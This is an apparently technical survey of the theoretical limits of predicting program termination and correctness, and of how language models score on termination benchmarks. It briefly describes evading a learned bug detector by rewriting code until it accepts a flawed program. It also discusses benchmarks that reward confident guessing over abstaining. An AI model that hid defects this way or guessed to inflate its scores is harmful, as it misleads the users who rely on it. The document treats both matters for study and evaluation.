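The opposite of Hamkins and Miasnikov's theorem is true for optimal languages. A language is optimal if no other language can describe outputs much more briefly. More exactly, for every other language there is a constant c such that any output of an n-bit program in that language is also the output of some program of at most n + c bits in the optimal one. In one such language, each program can begin with an interpreter for any other language, followed by raw data for the interpreter to run.

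In an optimal language, every predictor of halting is wrong about a share of programs that does not approach zero as programs get longer. Valmari traces results of this kind to Nancy Lynch's work of 1974, which dealt with algorithms that may answer "I don't know". Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, give a short proof. It uses the number K of halting programs of at most n bits. Since K is enough to settle halting for all of these programs, nobody can compress it to much less than n bits. Now suppose that a predictor is wrong about a share of only 2⁻ᵈ of them:

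1. Run the predictor on every program of at most n bits and count the answers "halts".
2. This count differs from K by at most the number of errors, so writing down the difference takes about n − d bits.
3. The predictor, the difference and the number d together determine K. Writing d takes only about log d bits, so the total is n − d bits plus a little.

If d were large, this would compress K too far. So d is below some constant, and the share of errors stays above some positive number, which depends on the predictor and may be smaller for a larger network. Bienvenu and colleagues also prove that a single minimum applies to all predictors, though a given predictor's share of errors may fall below it at some lengths, even infinitely many. Both results hold for predictors that use random numbers, such as a language model that samples its answer.

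The two theorems are compatible because they count programs differently. In an optimal language, a given 100-bit interpreter begins one in 2¹⁰⁰ of all longer programs, whatever their length, so any hard problems it can express keep that share as programs get longer. Among Turing machines with n states, the share that contains a fixed set of rules for m states is (4(n + 1))⁻²ᵐ. This share shrinks towards zero as n grows, so hard machines of any particular design become a vanishing fraction of the total.

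Some program analysers always stop and never give a wrong answer, but may answer "I don't know". Valmari proved that, for C++ programs together with their inputs, such an analyser must answer "I don't know" in at least 256^−(s+1) of all cases, where s is the size in bytes of a certain program that contains the analyser. He excluded comments because otherwise nearly all long programs would be shorter ones padded with comments. If s is 1,000, the guaranteed share is less than one in 10^2,410. The true share may be much larger, but the theorem gives no reason to expect even one such case in any test set.

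Bienvenu and colleagues also studied running times in optimal languages without assuming a distribution for them. Suppose we run all programs of at most n bits until no more than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the halting programs are still running. This takes at least about as long as the longest run of any halting program of slightly fewer than k bits. That time grows faster than any computable function as k increases, so no algorithm can compute a time limit like Calude and Stay's T when the programs are random but their running times are not assumed to be.

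### What a benchmark score measures

These theorems cover random strings and random tables of rules, not the code that people write. They show that accuracy depends as much on the choice of programs as on the predictor. The same method can be right about whether nearly all programs halt in one language and wrong about a fixed share of them in another, although halting is undecidable in both.

The undecidability of termination implies nothing about a finite set of small programs, so it gives no reason to be surprised when a model scores well on one. Copet, Carbonneaux, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report in *CWM* that they expected termination to be difficult for language models because it is undecidable, yet two models with 32 billion parameters reached about 94% on their benchmark of 230 small programs, half of which terminate. They caution that real code is larger and that infinite loops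 are rare in it, which changes how often a warning of non-termination is right.

Repeated programs can also inflate a score. Valmari considers languages in which programs may end with any amount of junk that the compiler ignores. For programs without input, a table of the answers for all short programs can then bring the error rate as close to zero as desired, because most long programs are short ones plus junk. A predictor's score can rise in the same way if the test set contains near-copies of its training programs.

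### Where the labels come from

The confidence bound requires c(p) to be known for every program in the test set. No algorithm can determine c(p) for all programs, so the labels have to come from tests, time limits, provers or people, and a predictor inherits the weaknesses of whichever source supplied its labels.

Alon and David (2022), in *Using Graph Neural Networks for Program Termination*, trained networks on programs that they had generated at random. They ran each program on many inputs and labelled it non-terminating if at least one run reached a time limit. These labels can be wrong in both directions. A program may loop forever only on an input that nobody tried, or it may stop long after the limit. Take this loop from one of their examples:

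```
while c > d: d = d - 2
```

In Python, the loop never ends if `c` starts greater than `d`. If integers have 64 bits and wrap around, `d` eventually passes the smallest possible value and becomes a large positive number, and the loop stops. Starting from 0, at a billion iterations per second, this takes about 146 years.

Whether a program reaches the time limit on one of these inputs is decidable, because one can run the program and see. A network could match every such label and still be wrong about termination. Its error rate on termination is at most the rate at which it disagrees with the labels plus the rate at which the labels are wrong. If the first is below 0.1% and the second is 2%, the bound is 2.1%, regardless of the size of the test set.

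Imperfect labels can still be useful for training. Alon and David tested their networks on 249 separately labeled programs from a verification competition. In the better design, the network gave a terminating program a higher score than a non-terminating one in about 93% of such pairs. Copet and colleagues also took their labels from competitions. When a model answered that a program doesn't terminate, it had to name an input as evidence, and it got credit if the label agreed and the program ran for more than five seconds on that input. A model could therefore get credit for an input on which the program is slow but does terminate.

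Labels from a sound prover are correct, but they exist only for programs the prover can settle. A test set of these programs therefore cannot show how accurate a predictor is on the cases where it would be most useful. Another method is to write programs with deliberate bugs. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes these labels as reliable but the programs as less realistic. It reports that artificial vulnerabilities were easier to detect than real ones, and that the ranking of detectors reversed between one collection and another.

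The common large datasets of security flaws take their labels from the history of real software. When a commit (a recorded change to the code) fixed a vulnerability, they label the earlier versions of the functions it changed as vulnerable. But these commits often also change functions that were not vulnerable. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) checked all 35,849 functions with this label in three widely used datasets. AI agents rebuilt the old software, searched for an input that triggered the flaw, and ran the same input on the fixed version. They confirmed 57.2% of the labels and corrected 19.0%. Another 22.3% remained undecided despite attempted attacks, and 1.5% could not be measured.

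Zhang and Chen then retested five existing detectors on two of the datasets with corrected labels. All five did worse on both, in one case by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. After retraining on the corrected labels, four of the five improved on each dataset. The detectors had apparently learned, in part, which functions security patches tend to change.

Labels of "not vulnerable" are harder to check, because running a program can confirm a flaw but generally cannot confirm that there is none. Zhang and Chen therefore did not treat a failed attack as evidence for a safe label. *Beyond the Diff* (2026), which presents a dataset of about 500,000 functions, warns that functions no fix has changed may contain unknown vulnerabilities. A detector that finds such a vulnerability is penalized for a false alarm.

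Sometimes the code that the predictor sees doesn't determine the right label. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, give the example of a function that divides by the argument `num_splits`. It crashes if the argument is zero, but whether that can happen depends on the rest of the program. They found that more than 90% of the functions in the most popular datasets cannot be judged without such context. A static analyser has the same problem, which is why its users often state a precondition, such as `num_splits > 0`. Without one, the question of whether the function is vulnerable has no definite answer. Zhang and Chen found 2,707 functions labelled both vulnerable and not vulnerable in the three datasets, and no predictor that reads only the function can match both labels.

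### Names and style

If over 90% of the functions don't contain enough information, high scores need another explanation. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the number of times each word occurs in a function, and it scored about as well as the leading detectors. Word counts cannot show whether a program checks a value before or after using it, since swapping the two lines doesn't change the counts. But they can reveal which project a function comes from or what it deals with, which may correlate with the label in a given dataset. This doesn't prove that the leading detectors use the same clues, but their scores are no evidence that they don't.

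A learned predictor that relies on clues such as variable names or line order may change its verdict when someone renames a variable or reorders independent lines. Experiments can test this by rewriting code without changing its behaviour. Sound analysers also depend on how code is written. For example, if `x` and `y` are always equal, `z = 0` and `z = x - y` give `z` the same value, but interval analysis may compute a wider range for the second.

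Any predictor or analyser that always answers must treat some equivalent programs differently, unless it accepts every program or rejects every program. If it gave the same answer for any two programs that compute the same function, it would decide a semantic property of programs, and by Rice's theorem only trivial semantic properties are decidable. Some kinds of sensitivity are still easy to remove. For example, a tool can rename all variables to `v1`, `v2` and so on before it judges a program, so that the original names don't affect its answer.

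Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour can make a sound analyser reject a correct program, but never accept an incorrect one. The same kind of rewrite can make a learned predictor miss a defect it had correctly flagged. Someone who wants to hide a bug can keep rewriting the code until the predictor accepts it, and a low error rate on ordinary code does not protect against this.

### What the predictor gains

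Because a predictor has no guarantee to maintain, it can return an answer when a sound analyser fails to reach one. Before Alon and David's network, work on termination had mostly used neural networks to propose a ranking function, a quantity used to prove that a loop ends, and left the proof to a solver. *Neural Termination Analysis* (2021) takes this approach, which gives a formal guarantee whenever it succeeds. Alon and David point out that someone has to translate the program into logic, that the resulting formulas may belong to an undecidable theory, and that the proof may need extra invariants. Their network needs only the program's syntax tree and always returns an estimate. A predictor can likewise return an estimate for code that calls a missing library or runs user input with `exec`.

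The second advantage is that a predictor can use information that has no effect on what the program does:

```
def days_left(deadline, today):
    return today - deadline
```

If both arguments are day numbers, this function never fails, so an analyser that looks for run-time errors will accept it. To report that the subtraction is the wrong way round, the analyser would need a specification, and programmers write one for very little of their code. The function's name suggests what the specification would be, and a network trained on a lot of code can learn which way round a function with this name should subtract. Comments, error messages and the places that call the function can provide similar evidence. Renaming everything to `v1` and `v2` would make the predictor less sensitive to style but would also destroy this information.

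Such a verdict depends on guesses about both the specification and the code. If the programmer meant to compute the number of days since the deadline, the function is correct and only its name is wrong. The warning may still be useful, because a reader can settle the question in seconds.

A prediction can also narrow the search for other tools. Alon and David trained a second network to mark the loop most likely to run forever. In one example, they cut the program down to that loop and used a fuzzer, a tool that automatically tries large numbers of inputs, to find an input that made it run for more than five seconds. The fuzzer found one within 6 seconds, compared with 12 for the whole program. The remaining code was `while a > b: a = 2`, and the input made `b` negative. It is easy to check that this loop never ends, because each pass sets `a` to 2, which is greater than `b`.

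## What limits remain if the verifier may abstain or give probabilities?

A verifier that may answer "don't know" can avoid every wrong answer, but it must then abstain on some programs that people could settle just by running them. A verifier that gives probabilities doesn't have to choose between yes and no, but no algorithm can give probabilities close to the truth for every program. An algorithm can still be right eventually, or right on average over a long sequence of programs, although nobody can compute in general how long that takes.

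### A program that a trusted verifier cannot accept

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- Accurate: every answer the system gives is correct, though it may abstain. If it makes random choices, any answer it could give must be correct.
- Trusted: some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
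- Human-level: whenever a person can prove the answer to a question, the system gives that answer with a probability above zero.

Let A be a verifier that reads a program and answers "well-behaved" if the program stops on every input, "not well-behaved" if it doesn't, or "don't know". A trace is a complete record of one run of A. Slightly simplified, the program that defeats A is:

```
def g(p, t):
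    if not is_trace(t, p): return "0"
    if verdict(t) != "well-behaved": return "0"
    return "not " + run(p, p, t)
```

Here `is_trace(t, p)` checks that `t` records a possible run of A on the program `p`, and `verdict(t)` reads A's answer from the record. The last line runs `p` on the pair (`p`, `t`) and puts "not " in front of its output.

If A is accurate, `g` is well-behaved. Checking a finished record takes finite time, so only the last line could run forever. `g` reaches that line only if `t` is a genuine record of A labeling `p` well-behaved. Since A is accurate, `p` then stops on every input, including (`p`, `t`).

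If A is accurate, it also never calls `g` well-behaved. Suppose it did, and let G be the text of `g` and T the trace of A's run on `g`. Both checks in `g(G, T)` succeed, so it outputs "not " followed by its own output. Since A is accurate, `g` is well-behaved, so `g(G, T)` stops and its output is finite. No finite text equals itself with "not " in front, so T cannot exist.

(Panigrahy and Sharan state this second lemma for every verifier, but the proof needs accuracy. A verifier that calls every program well-behaved will say so about `g` too. The call `g(G, T)` then calls itself forever, so there is no output to produce a contradiction, and the verifier was simply wrong.)

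An accurate verifier can't call `g` "not well-behaved" either, since that would be false, so it must abstain or run forever. But people who trust A can use the first lemma to prove that `g` is well-behaved. A never gives that answer, so it is not human-level.

The program `s` that defeated sound analysers called the analyser, so it worked only if the analyser always stopped. Because `g` only checks finished records, the proof still holds if A runs forever on some programs. It also holds if A makes random choices, since it rules out every trace that ends in "well-behaved", however unlikely.

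### A time limit, and other properties

The same conflict occurs for questions that are decidable. Fix a number T, and suppose that A has to say whether a program stops within T steps:

```
def b():
    if A(B, T) == "does not stop within T steps": return
    while True: pass
```

The program `b` runs the verifier A on its own text and stops only if A answers that `b` doesn't stop within T steps. If A gives this answer early enough, `b` does stop within T steps, so A is wrong. An accurate A that takes at most T − c steps, where c is a small constant, must therefore abstain. Yet anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that `b` doesn't stop within T steps, even if T is a trillion.

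A can still find the answer by simulating `b` for T steps, so the theorem only rules out a shortcut. Panigrahy and Sharan also apply the theorem to searching a graph (a network of points and links) that a short program describes. Each point can be a state of `b`, and each link one step of `b`. An accurate A then needs about as many steps as the graph has points to rule out a path from the first state to one where `b` has stopped.

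The result also extends to every non-trivial semantic property, just as Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting. For the property "returns the square of its input", the program runs A on its own text, returns a wrong number if A confirms the property, and otherwise returns the square. An accurate A never confirms the property, so the program always returns the square even though A can't confirm it. This construction requires that A always stops and that running A doesn't affect the property. If the property is "never deletes a file" and running A deletes temporary files, every program that runs A lacks the property, whatever A outputs.

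### Calibration for each program

Panigrahy and Sharan also weaken the demand for accuracy. A program may make random choices, so it may halt only with some probability. They call A calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with probability p above zero, the program's probability of halting is within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". The definition requires nothing of A on a program where it always abstains.

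A program can defeat such a verifier by running A on the program's own text many times and comparing how often A answers "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. The program loops forever if "halts" seems more likely than heads, and stops if it seems less likely. The test is wrong about which is more likely at most 1% of the time.

| Probability p that A answers "halts" | Probability that the program halts | What calibration requires |
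|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | More than 0.25 |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1, since the test rarely ends | Between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Above 0 but below 0.5 | At least 0.99 | Less than 0.75 |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | Nothing |

Only the last row is possible, so a calibrated A never answers "halts", even though the program halts with probability at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains, but this doesn't quite follow. A could answer "does not halt" a quarter of the time, because the true probability of not halting is at most 0.01, which is within 0.25 of that frequency.

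This definition of calibration is much stricter than the usual one because it still requires A to be accurate, with some allowance for noise. A program without random choices has a halting probability of 0 or 1, so under this definition A cannot answer "halts" for such a program with any probability between 0.25 and 0.75. If someone runs A many times and accepts only an answer it gives more than half the time, that answer will almost always be right.

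Ordinary calibration is measured over many cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the statistician Philip Dawid's requirement for weather forecasters, that it should rain on about a fraction t of the days given a forecast probability of t. A verifier that assigns a 60% chance of halting to each of 1,000 programs meets this requirement if 600 of them halt. The same verifier fails Panigrahy and Sharan's test on all 1,000. Replacing one of these programs with one designed to defeat the verifier changes the share that halts by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the theorem puts no practical limit on ordinary calibration.

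Ordinary calibration is also easy to achieve without knowing anything about individual programs. About 1.6% of Pérez-Acle's random programs were unsafe, so a verifier that assigned each one a 1.6% chance of being unsafe would be calibrated, but its probabilities would not distinguish safe programs from unsafe ones.

### What the human knows that the verifier doesn't

People who trust A have an advantage over it, because their proof assumes that A is accurate, and A can't use that assumption. A can verify that `g` is well-behaved if A is accurate, since the proof is short and needs no special insight. But if A assumed its own accuracy and answered "well-behaved", `g` would run forever on the trace of that answer, making A inaccurate.

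The people's conclusion is only as reliable as their reasons for trusting A. Tests can't justify assuming that A is accurate, because they only show that the error rate is probably low, and the proof requires it to be zero on an infinite set of programs. If they have a mathematical proof that A is accurate, their conclusion is sound, but another program could use that same proof, so being human gives them no advantage.

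As with sound analysers, someone can extend A to accept `g` and keep it accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan correctly reply that the same construction then applies to the extended verifier. But because someone can extend that verifier too, no particular program is beyond all accurate verifiers.

The hard programs also contain the verifier's own rules. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is about the worst case, but suggest that it may become plausible for programs to call the AI system itself as systems become more general. Many programs already call a language model, but few look up the model's verdict on their own code and then do the opposite, except perhaps as an attack.

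### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 used a similar argument to reach a much bolder conclusion, that human minds are not machines. Suppose some machine M can prove everything a human mathematician can. Gödel showed how to construct a statement of arithmetic that is true if and only if M never proves it. If M is consistent, it cannot prove this statement. Lucas and Penrose argued that the mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so can do something M cannot.

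Hilary Putnam had already pointed out the gap in 1960. The mathematician can prove that if M is consistent, the statement is true, but M can prove this too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that M is consistent. If M reproduces all of a person's mathematical reasoning, that person would have to know that their own reasoning is free of contradictions. People are sometimes wrong about this. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms he thought secure, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

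Similar tricks work on people. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with a sentence much like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Anyone else can assert it without contradicting themselves, but that is little evidence that they reason better than Lucas does.

Panigrahy and Sharan mention these objections and do not claim that people can do what no machine can. In their setup, people assume that A is accurate by definition, so nobody needs to explain how they know it. Their narrower result is rigorous and shows what follows from trusting a verifier, whether a person or a machine trusts it. Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and added that several theorems establish almost exactly that.

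### Does undecidability make hallucination inevitable?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model, such as a confident verdict that a faulty function is correct. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no training method can eliminate hallucinations. They treat a model as an algorithm that answers every input, and the truth as a function f that gives the one correct answer to each input. Their proof constructs an f that contradicts the models:

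1. List all the models of some kind, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. List all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. Let f(sᵢ) be an answer that differs from the answers of h₀ to hᵢ on sᵢ.
3. The model hₖ is then wrong about sₖ and every later input.

This result doesn't depend on undecidability, since an algorithm can compute f by running the models. The theorem shows that no model can learn every possible truth, but not that a model must be wrong about any particular subject. For example, simple algorithms correctly decide whether any given number is prime, even though there is also a function f that differs from their outputs.

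Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that any model that always answers "halts" or "does not halt" is wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would make it decide halting, which is impossible. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) extend this result in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* to models that give probabilities. For infinitely many programs, such a model gives the right answer a probability of at most one half. Otherwise, choosing the likelier answer would decide halting for all but finitely many programs, and a table could correct the rest.

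A model can make errors on infinitely many inputs and still err rarely. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that the probability of error can be made as small as desired, whatever the truth is and however inputs are distributed. For any fixed distribution, some finite set of inputs accounts for nearly all the probability, and a model can memorise the answers to those. They conclude that these impossibility proofs cannot explain the errors people see in practice.

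Their theorem needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with input length, and every example must have a correct answer. For halting, no algorithm can supply those answers, so the theorem gives no practical method for making errors rare. It does show that having infinitely many errors doesn't determine how often they occur. In the optimal languages discussed earlier, the share of errors stays above a positive number, but those results apply when all programs of a given length are equally likely and the length grows. Under a single fixed distribution over all programs, very long programs must become rare.

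The most direct reply is that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does well-formed calculations such as 3 + 8 with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". Xu and colleagues anticipate this reply. They agree that a model that never answers is never wrong, but argue that if it answers any question outside its training data, some possible truth would make that answer false. The calculator's answer would be false only if 3 + 8 did not equal 11, so the calculator is right. A sound program analysis likewise avoids errors about code by reporting "unknown" when it fails to reach a verdict.

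Xu and colleagues also accept that their theorem doesn't cover models with outside help, such as a knowledge base. Shi and colleagues model document retrieval as an oracle, an imaginary device that always returns the right answer. A model that repeats the oracle's answers makes no errors, but only because the oracle is defined to be right. A real database is a finite file, so a model and the database it searches together form an algorithm, and the halting proof still applies.

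Kalai and colleagues attribute actual errors to statistics and to how developers test models. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model trained only to predict text to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's repair to a program passes a set of tests. If a wrong answer also scores zero, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

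"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests stating a confidence threshold t in each question, then giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

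### What abstaining costs

The useful question about abstaining is how many programs a verifier can cover without making any errors. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, answers this with a classical result about pairs of sets that no algorithm can separate. One such pair consists of the programs without input that return 0 and those that return 1. Suppose that A always stops and says whether a given program returns 0, or else abstains:

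```
def e():
    if A(E) == "returns 0": return 1
    return 0
```

A program can run a verifier, A, on its own text to check whether it will return 0. If A answers "returns 0", the program returns 1 and A is wrong. If A gives any other response, the program returns 0, so an accurate A must have abstained. Either way, the program stops soon after A does, and anyone can find out what it returns by running it. An accurate verifier that always stops must therefore abstain on some programs whose results could be found by running them for slightly longer than the verifier takes.

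A verifier that may run forever can cover both sets by running each program and reporting the result, but it gives no answer for programs that never stop. Imamura points out that the limit also disappears in decidable subjects, such as statements about whole numbers that involve addition but not multiplication. His theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often a real verifier would have to abstain.

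*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) shows why a verifier may need to give up after a time limit instead of recognising in advance which questions are too hard. In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest time from two treatments that deliver a₁ and a₂ units per second. The best plan uses only the faster treatment, or any combination if the rates are equal. The rates are given as programs that compute them to any requested accuracy, so one rate could be written as 1 and the other as 0.999… with endless nines.

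Computing enough digits eventually shows which rate is larger if they differ, but no number of digits can show that they are equal. Bastounis and colleagues prove that any AI that always answers, however the numbers are written, will be wrong infinitely often. If the AI is written in MATLAB, the first sentence on which it fails is at most 3,300 characters longer than its code.

An AI that may abstain can compute digits for M minutes, answer if it finds a difference, and otherwise say "I don't know". It is never wrong, and with a large enough M, it answers every question in which the rates differ. But no algorithm can decide in advance exactly which questions those are. *The Missing "I Don't Know" (2026)* notes that Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that practical methods work this way. A model that abstains when its confidence score is low may make fewer errors, but its answers aren't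 guaranteed to be correct.

### Right in the limit

The AI in the last example never has to withdraw an answer, but an algorithm that may revise its answers can do more. E. Mark Gold's *Limiting Recursion* and Hilary Putnam's *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, both from 1965, study algorithms that keep producing guesses forever. Such an algorithm decides a question in the limit if its guess changes only finitely often and the final guess is right.

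Halting is decidable in the limit. An algorithm can start with the guess "never halts", run the program, and switch to "halts" if the program stops. It changes its guess at most once and is eventually right about every program. The same method works for safety, with "safe" as the guess until the program reaches a bad state.

The algorithm gives no signal when its guess has become final. For a program that never halts, the guess is right from the start, but the algorithm can never confirm this. If it could always detect when its guess was final, it would decide the halting problem. For the same reason, nobody can compute an upper bound on how long to wait.

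Other questions may require an algorithm to change its guess several times. For example, an algorithm can guess a binary digit of Ω, the halting probability, by reading it off the running total described earlier, and this guess may change many times before it settles.

Whether a program stops on every input is not decidable even in the limit. Given any algorithm that keeps revising its guess, we can write a program P that takes a number n, runs the algorithm on P itself, and stops once the algorithm guesses, at some step after n, that P does not stop on every input. If the guesses settle on "stops on every input", P runs forever when n is large. If they settle on "does not", P stops for every n. Either way, the final guess is wrong. In general, the properties decidable in the limit are those in both Π₂ and its counterpart Σ₂ ("there is, for every"), so equivalence and functional correctness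 with termination are not decidable in the limit either.

### Prices for mathematical statements

Guesses that change don't show how much confidence each one deserves. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in "this program halts" pays 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't, so a price of 0.7 means a probability of 70%.

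Every day, the algorithm sets new prices, and a separate program adds to a list of theorems of a chosen theory, such as ZF. The traders are all the programs that compute their trades for day n in time polynomial in n. Their trades may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't cause a jump in a trade.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every assignment of true or false to statements that is logically compatible with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all such assignments, its total losses are limited but its total gains are not. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits the market.

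Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this criterion. It simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and every day searches for prices at which their combined trades can make almost no profit, whatever the truth turns out to be. The price of each statement converges to 1 if the theory proves the statement, to 0 if the theory refutes it, and to a value strictly between 0 and 1 if the theory does neither.

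Three of their theorems concern halting. In each, an efficient procedure generates an endless sequence of programs with their inputs, and on day n the market assigns a probability to a statement about the n-th program.

- If every program in the sequence halts, the price of "program n halts" approaches 1 as n grows.
- If the theory proves of each program that it never halts, the price of "program n halts" approaches 0.
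- If no program in the sequence halts, then for any computable function f, the price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0.

For example, suppose that program n counts down from 10↑↑n, a tower of n tens, and then stops. Nobody can run even the fourth program to the end, but by the first theorem the prices still approach 1. If they were below 0.9 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait until the statement that the program halts appeared in the list of theorems, collect a profit of at least 0.1, and then buy again. It could repeat this forever, so its profit would have no upper limit.

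The third theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call learning not to anticipate halting, doesn't require a proof that the programs run forever. Suppose program n searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, starting from the n-th even number. If the conjecture is true, the logical inductor's probability for "program n finds one within 10↑↑n steps" approaches 0 as n grows, whether or not anyone proves the conjecture.

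Without a step limit, the probability assigned to a false statement about halting may not converge to 0. If ZF proves only true statements about programs, it can't settle whether the 215-state machine described earlier halts. With ZF as the theory, the probability of "this machine halts" therefore converges to a number above 0, although the machine never halts. The simple guessing algorithm is right about this machine from the start, but only because it guesses "never halts" about every program that is still running.

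The market can also handle programs that refer to its own prices. Suppose that program n computes the day-n price of "program n halts", halts if this price is below 0.5, and otherwise loops forever. If the price were clearly below 0.5 on infinitely many days, traders could profit by buying shares for less than 0.5 that would pay 1. If it were clearly above 0.5 on infinitely many days, they could profit by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices approach 0.5. Since each program either halts or doesn't, these prices fail Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of calibration, but no efficient trader can exploit them.

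### Why the prices give no useful bound today

The guarantees of logical induction apply as the number of days grows without limit. If someone replaced the prices of the first trillion days with nonsense, the criterion would still hold, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a finite number of days. So the price on any particular day, for any particular program, comes with no guarantee.

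No algorithm can compute how long to wait, either. Suppose one could find, for every statement, a day after which its price stays within 0.25 of the limit. For the statement "this program returns 0", the limit is 1 if the program returns 0, because the theory then proves the statement, and 0 if the program returns 1, because the theory then refutes it. The price on the computed day would therefore separate the programs that return 0 from those that return 1, which the program `e` above shows to be impossible.

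The trader in the countdown example profits only after the statement that a program halts appears in the list of theorems, which may take longer than any computable function of the program's length. In the meantime, the market can keep mispricing similar programs without violating the criterion. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it must simulate a growing collection of traders and search for suitable prices by brute force.

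## How well do language models predict what programs do?

Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering, score about as well as the best specialised tools at predicting whether benchmark programs terminate. They do worse on programs that are long or run for many steps, and they often give the right answer without being able to justify it.

### A competition for termination tools

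*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested five language models on the termination tasks of the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). The 2,328 tasks are C programs averaging about 6,000 tokens. Each program can receive arbitrary values, much like user input, and the task is to determine whether it stops for all of them. About 66% of the programs do.

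The competition penalises wrong answers heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", and it does | +2 |
| "Doesn't terminate", correct and with a valid witness | +1 |
| "Doesn't terminate", correct but without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Doesn't terminate", but it does | −16 |
| "Terminates", but it doesn't | −32 |

A witness is a certificate of non-termination. It describes a path through the program that leads into a cycle, and a checker accepts it only if some run can follow that path forever.

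Under these rules, answering "terminates" is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 32/34, or about 94%. The threshold for "doesn't terminate" is the same if the witness is certain to be valid, but rises to 97.5% if only 41% of witnesses are valid. The final score weights four categories of program equally, although the smallest has 34 programs and the largest about 1,800, so a mistake in the smallest lowers the score about 50 times as much as one in the largest.

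Each model answered every task 20 times. Sultan and colleagues calculated one score from a single randomly chosen answer per task. For a second score, they drew ten of the 20 answers, ignored any "unknown", and accepted a verdict only if all the remaining answers agreed. Otherwise, they counted the result as "unknown".

| Model or tool | Score, one answer | Score, ten unanimous answers | "Unknown" with ten answers | Valid witnesses |
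|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON (tool) | 3,685 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% | 40.7% |
| UAutomizer (tool) | 3,334 | – | – | – |
| Code World Model | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% | 24.8% |
| AProVE (tool) | 2,219 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% | 27.3% |

The maximum score is 4,079. With ten answers, GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third, behind PROTON. With one answer, GPT-5 would have come third. GPT-4o, the only one of the five models without a reasoning mode, scored far below 0 with one answer, while a program that always outputs "unknown" would score 0.

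GPT-5 also did well on a more common measure, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a model misses cases or makes false claims. With one answer per task, it scored 0.98 for programs that terminate and 0.97 for those that don't.

The comparison with the tools is approximate. The tools had 15 minutes of processor time per task, while the models ran on other hardware and were not official entrants. Sultan and colleagues also used only one witness checker, while the competition uses several, so the models' scores may be slightly too low.

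### Why unanimity helps but guarantees nothing

Requiring ten matching answers removes errors that a model makes only some of the time. If a model has a 20% chance of wrongly saying that a particular program terminates, and its answers are independent, it will make that error in all ten answers about once in ten million sets of ten. Qwen3-32B gained the most among the reasoning models, which suggests that it made many errors of this kind.

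The rule does little about consistent errors. If each answer independently has a 95% chance of being wrong, all ten are wrong about 60% of the time, and a misconception that affects every answer always passes. The ten answers are likely to share misconceptions because they come from the same weights and the same prompt.

Agreement between a model's samples shows only that the model is consistent, so unlike a sound analyser's proof, it doesn't guarantee anything about the program. PROTON, the winning tool, may not be fully sound either. According to Sultan and colleagues, its non-termination answers are sound, but for termination it can fall back on "high-confidence" checks.

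### Right verdicts without evidence

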